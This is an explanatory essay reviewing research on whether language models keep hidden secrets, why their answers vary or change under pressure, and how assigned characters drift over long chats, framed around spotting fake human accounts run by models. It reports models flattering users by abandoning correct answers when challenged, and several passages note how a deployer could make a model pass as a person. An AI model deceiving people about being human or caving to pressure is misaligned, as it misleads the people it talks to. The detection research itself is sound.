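The usual tests of working memory can't settle the question. In an *n-back* task, a person sees items one at a time and must say whether each matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier, such as two. Researchers who give this task to a language model generally put all the items in its context. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) points out that the model can then look up the answer there.

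Baldelli and colleagues designed a test whose answer appears nowhere in the visible text. A simple program asks the model to choose an English word privately, then guesses letters, favouring common ones. After four turns, the researchers make several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its word. They then ask about that word and four others that fit the blanks and guesses equally well, using a separate copy for each word and allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The model passes if it says yes to the word it revealed and no to the other four. It also fails if it gave the word away during the game.

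If each copy guesses blindly, saying yes with probability q independently of the others, the chance of passing is q(1 − q)⁴, which is at most about 8%.

The researchers ran each combination of model, task and memory design 50 times. They used two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. In the second task, the model played a patient with a hidden condition, and the program asked about symptoms as a student practising diagnosis might. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, and the number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

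| Task and what the model received | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, plus all earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, plus private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Medical, visible conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Medical, plus all earlier reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
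| Medical, plus private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

When the models had only the visible conversation, they did little better at Hangman than a good blind guesser. Even if these four models can hold a word in the way described above, they seldom do. The result doesn't depend much on when the researchers copy the conversation. When they repeated the Hangman test on the larger gpt-oss model with copies made after two, four, six and eight turns, its score stayed between 8% and 18%.

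Baldelli and colleagues call the private notes a *private working memory*, a short text that software adds to the prompt on every turn and the user never sees. In one game the notes recorded the word "planet", the five remaining lives and the letters guessed so far. In the version shown in the table, a separate call to the model rewrote the notes after every reply. Leaving the timing of updates to the model worked less well. Qwen3 32B passed 12% of its Hangman runs that way, compared with 92% when the notes were rewritten after every reply. The notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as many.

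Ordinary memory products didn't help with Hangman. Mem0 and three similar systems scored between 0% and 14%, because they save what is said in the conversation. In one game, Mem0 stored the fact that the user wanted to guess the letter H, but it couldn't store the secret word because the word had never come up.

The medical results are less clear. Mem0 raised gpt-oss 120B's score from 26% to 50%, close to the 54% it reached with all its earlier reasoning, although the paper says that such systems perform no better than plain models. One possible explanation is that separate copies of a model can agree without any memory if they favour the same answer. When asked to reveal the condition, gpt-oss 120B strongly favoured sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. A copy that has to pick a condition from scratch may well pick sarcoidosis again, accidentally producing the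 same effect as the PLANET trick.

### Different ways of failing

The models failed in different ways. The smaller gpt-oss model tended to answer no to every candidate, including the word another copy of it had just revealed. The larger one often answered yes to several words in Hangman, but in the medical task it also tended to answer no to every candidate. Some copies rejected the revealed answer and accepted a different one.

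In the medical task, Qwen3 32B also often named the hidden condition before anyone asked. Better memory can't fix that, and the model scored no more than 20% with any of the designs. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and openness overrides the rules of the game, but they don't test this explanation.

The experiment has no human comparison, because nobody can copy a person halfway through a conversation. But a person could answer the same five questions in turn, and most adults would presumably say yes only to the word they had in mind. If so, the copying test would separate people from plain models better than almost any other test, though very few people can run it.

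### Which products now keep their reasoning

A model's reasoning trace is a natural place to write down a secret, and the retained-reasoning scores in the table show how much that can help. The three commercial products that the researchers tried in November 2025 ran on GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, which did not retain their reasoning by default. OpenAI and Anthropic changed that default with later models, and Google's *Thought Signatures* dates the same change to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came after Gemini 3.

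All three companies now sell models that can use their earlier reasoning, but the developer's software can still lose it. At OpenAI and Google, the developer must either let the company store the conversation or send the reasoning back, in encrypted form, with each new message. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the company's server manages the reasoning automatically under the first option. OpenAI also has a setting that limits a model to its current reasoning, and Google suggests clearing old reasoning to save money in long conversations. Reasoning can also be lost when a conversation switches models. For example, if it moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic drops the first model's reasoning because the second can't read it. Anthropic says the Claude app handles the reasoning for its users.

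Practice varies among other AI companies. Moonshot AI tells developers who use its Kimi K3 model to send back each reply complete with its reasoning. Mistral AI gives the same advice and warns that a model performs worse without the reasoning. According to DeepSeek's guide *Thinking Mode*, earlier reasoning carries over only if the model used a tool, such as a search engine. The Chinese version makes this depend on whether the developer offered the model any tools. Under either rule, a DeepSeek model with no tools loses its Hangman word after the first reply.

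People who run an open model themselves can choose whether to keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends keeping the reasoning through a series of tool calls, but only until the model gives its final answer. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, offers a setting that preserves reasoning from all previous turns. The operator of a fake account may use any of these arrangements, and the person at the other end can't tell which.

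Even when the software keeps all the reasoning, it keeps the secret only if the model wrote it there. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude sometimes skips reasoning for a simple request, and "think of a word" is a simple request. GPT-5.1 wrote no reasoning trace in its Hangman game, according to Baldelli and colleagues. A newer model that skips reasoning would have no secret to carry over and could be making up its answers, as Gemini 3 did.

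### What one conversation can reveal

Someone chatting with a stranger sees only one version of the conversation. The model only has to stay consistent with its earlier replies in that version, which are in its context. A program with a good dictionary could host Hangman without choosing a word, by checking that at least one word still fits after each reply. No player could prove that the program hadn't chosen a word, because a host who had chosen the final word at the start could have given the same answers.

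Language models make more mistakes than such a program, and they sometimes have to play without a dictionary. A model may fill in letters until no English word fits, or finish by revealing a word that contains a letter it has already ruled out. It may also overlook a repeated letter. If a host placed a single A in second position and then revealed GALAXY, the A in fourth position would show the mistake. Such errors are more likely in long games, because every answer leaves fewer words to choose from. They are less likely in twenty questions, because many objects fit most sets of answers.

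People also misspell words, miss double letters and occasionally change their secret word when the other player gets close. Nobody seems to have measured how often human hosts do this, so it's hard to say how strongly a single bad answer suggests a model. A final word that contradicts several earlier answers is probably rarer among people, unless they are cheating or not paying attention.

The choice of word is another clue. In the experiment, gpt-oss 120B chose "planet" most often and gpt-oss 20B chose "python", while the two Qwen3 models tended to choose "elephant" and "apple". A single game with "planet" is weak evidence, since people choose it too. But if several friends play separate games with the same account and it picks "planet" every time, they have better grounds for suspicion, because a person would probably vary the word.

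Users of an ordinary chat app, who already know they are talking to a model, can sometimes make their own copies of the conversation by editing an earlier message or asking for a reply again. If the model reveals JUNGLE the first time and SYSTEM the second, it probably had no fixed word. A person on a dating site can't do this, but they can ask their partner to write the word on paper at the start and send a photograph of it afterwards. When the researchers challenged Gemini, it generated a similar proposal, which was to print a hash (a code computed from the word) so that the user could check at the end that the word hadn't changed. The hash would expose a change of word but wouldn't help the model recover the word, because hashes are designed to be hard to reverse.

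Secrets also come up outside games. A man tells his date that he has planned a surprise for Saturday, and she asks whether it is outdoors and whether she will need a coat. If the man is a language model with no stored plan, it makes up each answer as it goes, and the answers may not fit together. It might say that the surprise is outdoors and that she won't need a coat, then settle on an ice rink. This can happen only while the plan is neither stated nor saved. Once the model mentions the ice rink, the plan is in the transcript, and a deployer can also write the plan into the system prompt. Many people also announce a surprise before they have planned it.

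## Why answers vary between askings and change under pressure

A model playing Hangman that has not stored a secret word may name a different one each time someone asks for it. Its answers can also vary on any other question that its training and the text it has been given don't settle, such as what its favourite film is. On other questions the answers vary too little, and hundreds of separate chats produce the same number or the same metaphor. Answers can also change during a chat because someone objects.

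### Temperature and disagreement

The network gives every possible next token a score, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

Here xᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose someone asks a stranger online whether they prefer tea or coffee. The model behind the account gives "tea" a score of 2.00, "coffee" 1.15, and everything else a score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, exp(2.00) is 7.39 and exp(1.15) is 3.16, so the probability of "tea" is 7.39/10.55, or 70%. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 85%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 60%.

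If two people ask in separate conversations, both hear "tea" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both hear "coffee" 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they hear different answers. In general,

P(two askings disagree) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is now the probability of a whole answer, however the model words it. At a temperature of 0.5 the disagreement falls to 26%, and at 2 it rises to 48%. More askings make a contradiction more likely. At a temperature of 1, five friends all hear the same answer with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or 17%, so they have an 83% chance of finding a contradiction when they compare notes.

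### How often people change their answers

People also change their answers when asked again. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports how 200 people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. They repeated 80% of their answers on a general social survey, 58% on a personality test and 53% of their choices in economic games. Claude Opus 5.5, playing the same people based on interviews with them, repeated 96%, 92% and 89% respectively when the researchers ran it twice.

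On those figures, a changed survey answer is five times as likely to come from a person as from the model. The comparison is uneven because the people lived through two weeks while the model received identical input both times, but someone comparing two chats with the same account may face the same situation. An interview also specifies far more about a person than a short persona prompt would, so the answers of a fake account built on such a prompt should vary more.

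Some models answer more consistently than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) put the same survey questions to three models ten times at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found people steadier than models, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 between two sittings of a personality test. But it measured the models differently, by the spread of their scores over 100 runs, and those models are now old.

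Changed opinions are therefore poor evidence that a conversation partner is a model. Changes in basic personal facts are better evidence, because people hardly ever vary these unless they are lying. If a persona prompt doesn't mention a home town, the model has to make one up, and it may tell one friend Leeds and another Bristol. A deployer can prevent this by adding a home town to the prompt.

### Why one conversation hides the variation

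Within a single chat, the first answer stays in the context, and the model usually sticks to it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B a set of 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes leaving the first one in the transcript and sometimes replacing it with "xx". When the transcript included the first answer and no new information, the model never changed its answer, even at a temperature of 1. When the first answer was missing, it sometimes switched.

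In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong number, it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was left in place, so it was doing more than copying. People also favour choices they have already made, so standing by an earlier answer does little to show whether a partner is a person or a language model.

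Requests for something random are an exception. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models the same questions 30 times in fresh chats and 30 times in a row in one chat. In fresh chats, GPT-4o chose 7 as its random digit 70% of the time. In one long chat, where it could see its earlier choices, it chose every digit about equally often. Its opinions shifted less, and it gave its most common answer to questions about preferences 89% of the time in fresh chats and 68% of the time in one chat. A person asked to name a favourite digit 30 times in a row would presumably keep naming the same one, but people rarely repeat a question that often in a conversation.

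### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the most likely token. In theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same reply. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large Qwen3 model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

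Rounding can make a model answer the same question differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number it handles at once affects the order of its sums, so one user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, this version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

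Rounding matters only when the leading tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those near 0 or 1.

Variation between answers can't show that the writer is a model, since people don't repeat themselves word for word either. The shared opening is much more suspicious, because no two people would independently write the same 75 or so words about Feynman.

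### Favourite numbers

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked small open models for a random whole number and calculated the exact probability of each reply instead of counting samples. Instruction tuning made the choices less even in all 15 models that were compared before and after it. Before tuning, the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 spread its choices fairly evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30. Afterwards it gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. By the disagreement formula, two fresh chats with the tuned model would give different numbers less than once in a thousand times.

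The favourite number depends on the model. One Qwen3 model chose 15 with 99.3% probability, so a tester who expects 17 would miss it. For numbers from 1 to 10, the tuned models' favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 tests.

People also favor 7. Ansari cites pooled psychology studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind. Compared with GPT-4o's 70%, that gives a single 7 a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favor of the model, though the two questions were worded differently. If three separate accounts all answer 7, the ratio in favor of one model behind all of them, rather than three people, is about 15.

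Asking for a number from a larger range doesn't separate people from models much better. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a YouTube survey of 200,000 people, who favoured 7, 37, 73 and 77 from the numbers up to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. Multiples of ten were the least popular numbers in the YouTube survey, and Ansari found that tuned models almost never choose them either, though Ansari treats this as a habit with no counterpart in the human research the study cites. Some bot tests rely on questions of this kind, but a scaffold can defeat them with an ordinary random number generator.

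### Similar answers from different accounts

Longer answers resemble one another as well. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to score how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

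Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will be somewhat alike. Among pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but the study had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

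A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with people. The researchers took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each already answered by several people, and gave them to 23 open models. The average similarity was 0.857 between two replies from the same model, 0.750 between replies from different models, and 0.657 between replies from different people. Models wrote about four times as much as people, but the gap between the same-model and different-people figures hardly changed when the researchers cut every text to 500 characters. In Basque, though, different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

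These results are much more useful to a moderator who can compare hundreds of accounts than to someone in a single chat. A person who suspects their partner could put the same question to a chatbot and compare the replies, but a human might also answer "time is a river", since the metaphor is old and nobody has measured how often people choose it. The similarity between replies is also fairly easy to reduce. Schaeffer and colleagues made replies more varied by changing the prompt, and giving each account a different persona would probably do the same.

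### When someone objects

Models that keep their answers when nobody challenges them can readily change them when somebody disagrees. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes told the model that a second model had chosen the other answer, and how accurate that second model usually was. The original model then switched 39% of the time when its own first answer was visible and 85% when it was hidden.

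Some switching is reasonable. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. A shift that large would lower the confidence in this example to 37%, and the model would switch.

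*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, the next message offered another wrong answer and the choice to stick or switch, and so on until the wrong answers ran out. The models' scores were on average 14 to 17 percentage points lower, depending on the question set, than when they received all the options at once. Llama 3.1 70B lost 17 to 29 points, while GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost at most 2.5.

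The paper's headline figure, an average loss of up to 30%, comes from a second test, in which the researchers removed the right answer and the model had to keep choosing "none of the above" as the wrong answers were presented one by one. These losses are doubtful. For every model and question set, the paper's table gives the same starting score as in the first test, to the decimal. Yet according to the text, several large models did no better than chance at picking "none of the above" from a full list. The losses therefore seem to compare scores on two different tasks.

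Guo and colleagues also report that after answering "none of the above", many models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly equal rates. Their figures show this clearly for only five of the 17 models: three Qwen3 models and the two smallest models, which have a billion weights each. On US medical licensing questions, the average model accepted 66% of right suggestions and 36% of wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of right suggestions and 4% of wrong ones.

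The three Qwen3 models followed either kind of suggestion about half the time. In the first test, they kept the right answer to the end in about 6% of the licensing questions and 13% of the others. Those figures are close to the chances of winning four and three coin tosses in a row, respectively, so these models may have been choosing at random rather than giving in.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gave models the unanimous wrong answers of several peers. Among models with at least 27 billion weights, only 2 of 36 combinations of model and task had the model going along with its peers more than 20% of the time. The study has no human comparison, but in Solomon Asch's well-known 1951 experiment, people judged the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32% of the time. Model rates above 32% came mostly from tasks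 that the models did badly even without the peers. Asch's subjects had to contradict people in person, which is harder than disagreeing in text. Still, a partner who gives in to a wrong majority is at least as likely to be a person as a large model.

### Repeated challenges

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, challenged models up to nine times in a row with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", and never gave a reason. They describe the results with a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. If a is the share of right answers now, p the chance that a right answer becomes wrong after a challenge, and q the chance that a wrong one becomes right, the share after the next challenge is

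a′ = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

With invented values of 10% for p and 5% for q, a model that starts at 80% falls to 73% after one challenge and 44% after nine. In the long run the share settles at q / (p + q), which is 33% here, although about 7% of individual answers still change at each challenge.

Gemini 1.5 Flash's first answers to mathematics questions were 41.4% accurate, but its predicted long-run accuracy when challenged with "Are you sure?" was 25.8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% after five rounds of "You are wrong", each with a reworded version of the question. When He and colleagues repeated the question to Gemini without any challenge, its accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so the challenges caused most of the drop. GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% accuracy on very hard questions, and challenges raised this by about 2 points, probably because switching answers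 at random sometimes produces the right one.

These models are old, and the study didn't test people the same way. By the third "Are you sure?", most people would probably ask what was wrong with their answer. A partner who politely changes a factual answer back and forth without ever asking what was wrong with it is behaving more like the models in this experiment.

How sure the partner was at first also affects whether it changes its answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes models that abandon an answer despite being certain of it from models that give way because they were unsure. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its mind more often when its initial confidence was low. Unsure people give way too, so a change of mind about a hard exam question is weak evidence that the partner is a model.

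A fact that people are always sure of, such as where they grew up, makes a better test. A man who grew up in Leeds will not accept a stranger's claim that he grew up in Bristol. If a model's persona prompt doesn't include a home town, the model has only its earlier reply to go on, and it might apologise and agree with the stranger. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

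## How an assigned character weakens over a long conversation

*Persona drift* is the gradual loss of an assigned character over a conversation. The persona prompt, which describes the character, comes at the start and stays the same length as the conversation grows. Suppose a deployer tells a model to be Danny, a plumber from Leeds who types in lower case and hates long messages. Two hours later, the model might answer a question about pensions in four neat paragraphs and offer to explain further.

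Late in a long conversation, the prompt that assigned the character competes with two other influences on the model's replies. These are the transcript, including the model's own earlier replies, and the thorough, polite manner the model learned in instruction tuning. Explanations of drift differ over which of the two weakens the character.

### The dilution argument

If a network spread its attention evenly, a prompt of s tokens in a context of t tokens would receive s/t of it. A 300-token prompt would get 10% in a 3,000-token context and 1% in a 30,000-token one. At speaking pace, a chat reaches 3,000 tokens in about 15 minutes and 30,000 in about two and a half hours. On this account, Danny fades because his description takes up a shrinking share of the context.

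A trained network does not spread its attention evenly over the text, and it could in principle keep giving half of it to the prompt throughout a long conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured the prompt's share in one attention unit of the small Llama 2 model over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply by the start of the next reply, after the partner's message had come in. Under even attention, it would have shrunk a little with every new token, whoever wrote it. The paper offers an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model of the network, in which generated text stays close, in its internal representation, to the text the network started from, while another party's words can introduce something new.

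The same study made an early measurement of drift. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to be very happy. In each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and checked the answer with a short program. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the larger Llama 2 model followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen.

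Li and colleagues tested whether falling attention causes drift by increasing the model's attention to the prompt. They replaced the prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%, and a share of 10% becomes 32%. The model then kept to its prompt better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. However, more attention to the prompt would help against any competing influence, so this result doesn't show that fading attention caused the drift.

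A more recent study also found an effect that length alone doesn't explain. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models personal questions after part of a real programming session, and again after meaningless filler of the same length and layout. The models had no assigned character, so the study measured drift from their trained assistant manner. After the filler, one model answered that it had no favourite programming language, but after the real session it chose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap could appear at the earliest point measured, and it didn't grow steadily as the session went on.

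### The pull of the assistant

The rival explanation is that the model drifts from an assigned character back toward the one it learned in training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each network's internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a scale with consultants and evaluators at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The models' normal assistant character was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the difference between the average activity for the assistant and the average for all the other roles.

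Moving a model along this axis changes how fully it takes on a role. When Qwen3 32B was prompted to be a debugger and the user asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The network's internal activity therefore affects whether the model answers as the assistant or as an assigned human character, and the assistant can displace the character as early as the first reply.

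A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on what its partner has just said than on a steady drift toward or away from the assistant end. Lu and colleagues also ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which the models had no persona prompt. Helping with code and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while talking about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

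If the same holds for assigned characters, a request for a packing list should make Danny sound more like the assistant, and a late-night talk about his divorce should not. A case in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) suggests the opposite. At turn 8, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write as a formal Victorian correspondent who never uses contractions. It did so until turn 16, when it answered an emotional message with "That's a great point! I totally agree". The same pattern appeared in 71% of the persona failures sampled across seven models. Emotional messages may disrupt any character a model is playing, including the assistant, but nobody has tested the assistant and an assigned character side by side.

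### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest test of assigned characters. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones, played eight fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the chats in a large public collection. The longest reached 110,000 tokens, but all of them fitted within the models' context windows, so the persona prompt stayed in the input throughout.

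In half of the conversations, the user asked the character about itself, such as what its favourite book was. In the other half, the user set ordinary tasks, such as planning four days in Lyon or giving a recipe for shortbread. Another model scored each reply for the character's knowledge, its style and whether it stayed in role. All three scores fell in both kinds of conversation, but further when the user set tasks. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. A likely reason is that an answer about Lestat's past adds more of Lestat's voice to the transcript, while a shortbread recipe adds more of the assistant's.

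As the characters faded, the models behaved more as they did without a persona. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved from the character's towards the plain model's. Software also found word patterns that separated the two, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston, the braggart from *Beauty and the Beast*, and "As an AI" for the plain model. By the end of the conversations, it found 41% fewer of these patterns.

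Dilution would also produce this return to the plain assistant, because as the persona prompt loses influence, each reply depends more on trained habits and on the rest of the transcript. The two explanations are therefore compatible. However, the contrast between character talk and task talk rules out a version of dilution in which only the conversation's length matters.

Some characters drift into a style that suits neither the character nor the usual assistant. In *PersonaArena* (2026), a model plays Henry Long, a down-to-earth supermarket owner discussing tyres in a service waiting room. By round 10, he is describing how someone's foot-tapping fades into "the room's calibrated rhythm".

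Larger models lost less of their character than smaller ones in the hundred-round test, though even the largest lost some. Newer models can be very good at following explicit instructions over a conversation. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 62% of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 90%, GPT-5.4 kept 94% and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept 100%. Those figures cover instructions of every kind, however, and a simple rule such as avoiding contractions is probably easier to follow than an instruction to maintain a personality.

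### When the partner is also a model

Two fake accounts may end up talking to each other, with no human taking part. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation drifted towards an *attractor state*, a pattern of behaviour that a conversation tends to settle into whatever its subject. Each model had its own typical end state, and the drift happened even without instructions to argue for or against. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models, while Grok 4.1 was the most negative and agreed least.

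When two different models debated, their last messages were on average 24% closer to each other in meaning than the end points each reached when debating a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano moved 59%. Partners of Claude Haiku also began to comment on the conversation, and partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering. The assistant persona that a model returns to as its assigned character fades therefore differs between models, and it can become more like the conversation partner.

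The best-known attractor state occurs when Claude Opus 4 talks to itself. According to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic found in 2025 that over 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed. A human would presumably break the loop by changing the subject or leaving.

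A model can also take over its partner's role. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), one model played a client with a problem and another played the adviser. Human raters looked for conversations in which either speaker wrote at least one message that suited the other's role better, such as a client giving advice. They found this in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. The rate fell to zero when the software relabelled the history for each model, marking its own messages as "self" and the rest as "partner". Confusion over who wrote what therefore seems to be a large part of the cause, although a client who starts giving advice is also moving towards the assistant role that the model learned.

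### An agent that lost its instructions

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord, stopped answering as Paul. When the user sent an ordinary greeting, the agent replied that it couldn't message anyone on Discord and referred to Paul as someone else. It went back to talking as Paul after the user objected that they were reading its messages on Discord.

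Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the agent's failure to software that supplied the persona prompt at the start of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation history stayed intact. He had first suspected the automated check-ins that filled the conversation before the greeting, but when he replayed the incident or variants of it with the persona prompt in place, the agent never failed in 46 attempts.

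This gave him a way to remove the prompt and keep the transcript. Without the persona prompt, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, by denying that it was on Discord, treating Paul as a third party or sending the user an automated acknowledgement. It failed in none of 20 sessions when the prompt was supplied on every turn. Raising the number of check-ins from one to 15 didn't make failure more likely, which is hard to reconcile with gradual dilution. When a conversation rich in Paul's character preceded the prompt's removal and no check-in followed, the agent kept its identity in all 20 sessions. A transcript can evidently maintain a character for at least one turn after the prompt is removed.

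The user's objection restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. The recovery was often superficial, though someone who kept chatting might not have noticed. In a larger set of trials, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had their persona prompt.

The study covers one model and one set of software. The agent also still had the general instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may have contributed to the identity it fell back on. Whatever the source of that identity, an account that calls itself Danny on Monday and Claude on Tuesday has shown the other person that it is a language model, though models sometimes name the wrong maker.

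### Reminders

The obvious remedy is to repeat the instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared several ways of doing so in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four models rated the student's behaviour in those messages on a clinical scale from 0 to 54, with higher scores for stronger symptoms. The software could insert a reminder, hidden from the friend, before the student's next reply.

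| What the software inserted | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona prompt, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona prompt, when the score had shifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

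Without reminders, most of the symptoms had disappeared after 14 replies, a steep loss for models of this quality. Some of the loss may be natural, because a real student would also run out of things to say about losing homework. The study had no human students for comparison.

The 87% figure is a generous estimate for two reasons. First, it covers only the period after reminders could begin to work, and scores had already dropped by then. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with the tailored instructions and 19.9 without any reminders, so the instructions reduced the decline by about 61%. Second, the model that wrote the instructions saw the same list of symptoms that the raters used, so it was tailoring them to what the raters measured. Even so, the result suggests that a specific reminder such as "you haven't lost your train of thought for a while" works better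 than a general one such as "remember who you are". A deployer could easily automate such notes, though this would require extra calls to a model.

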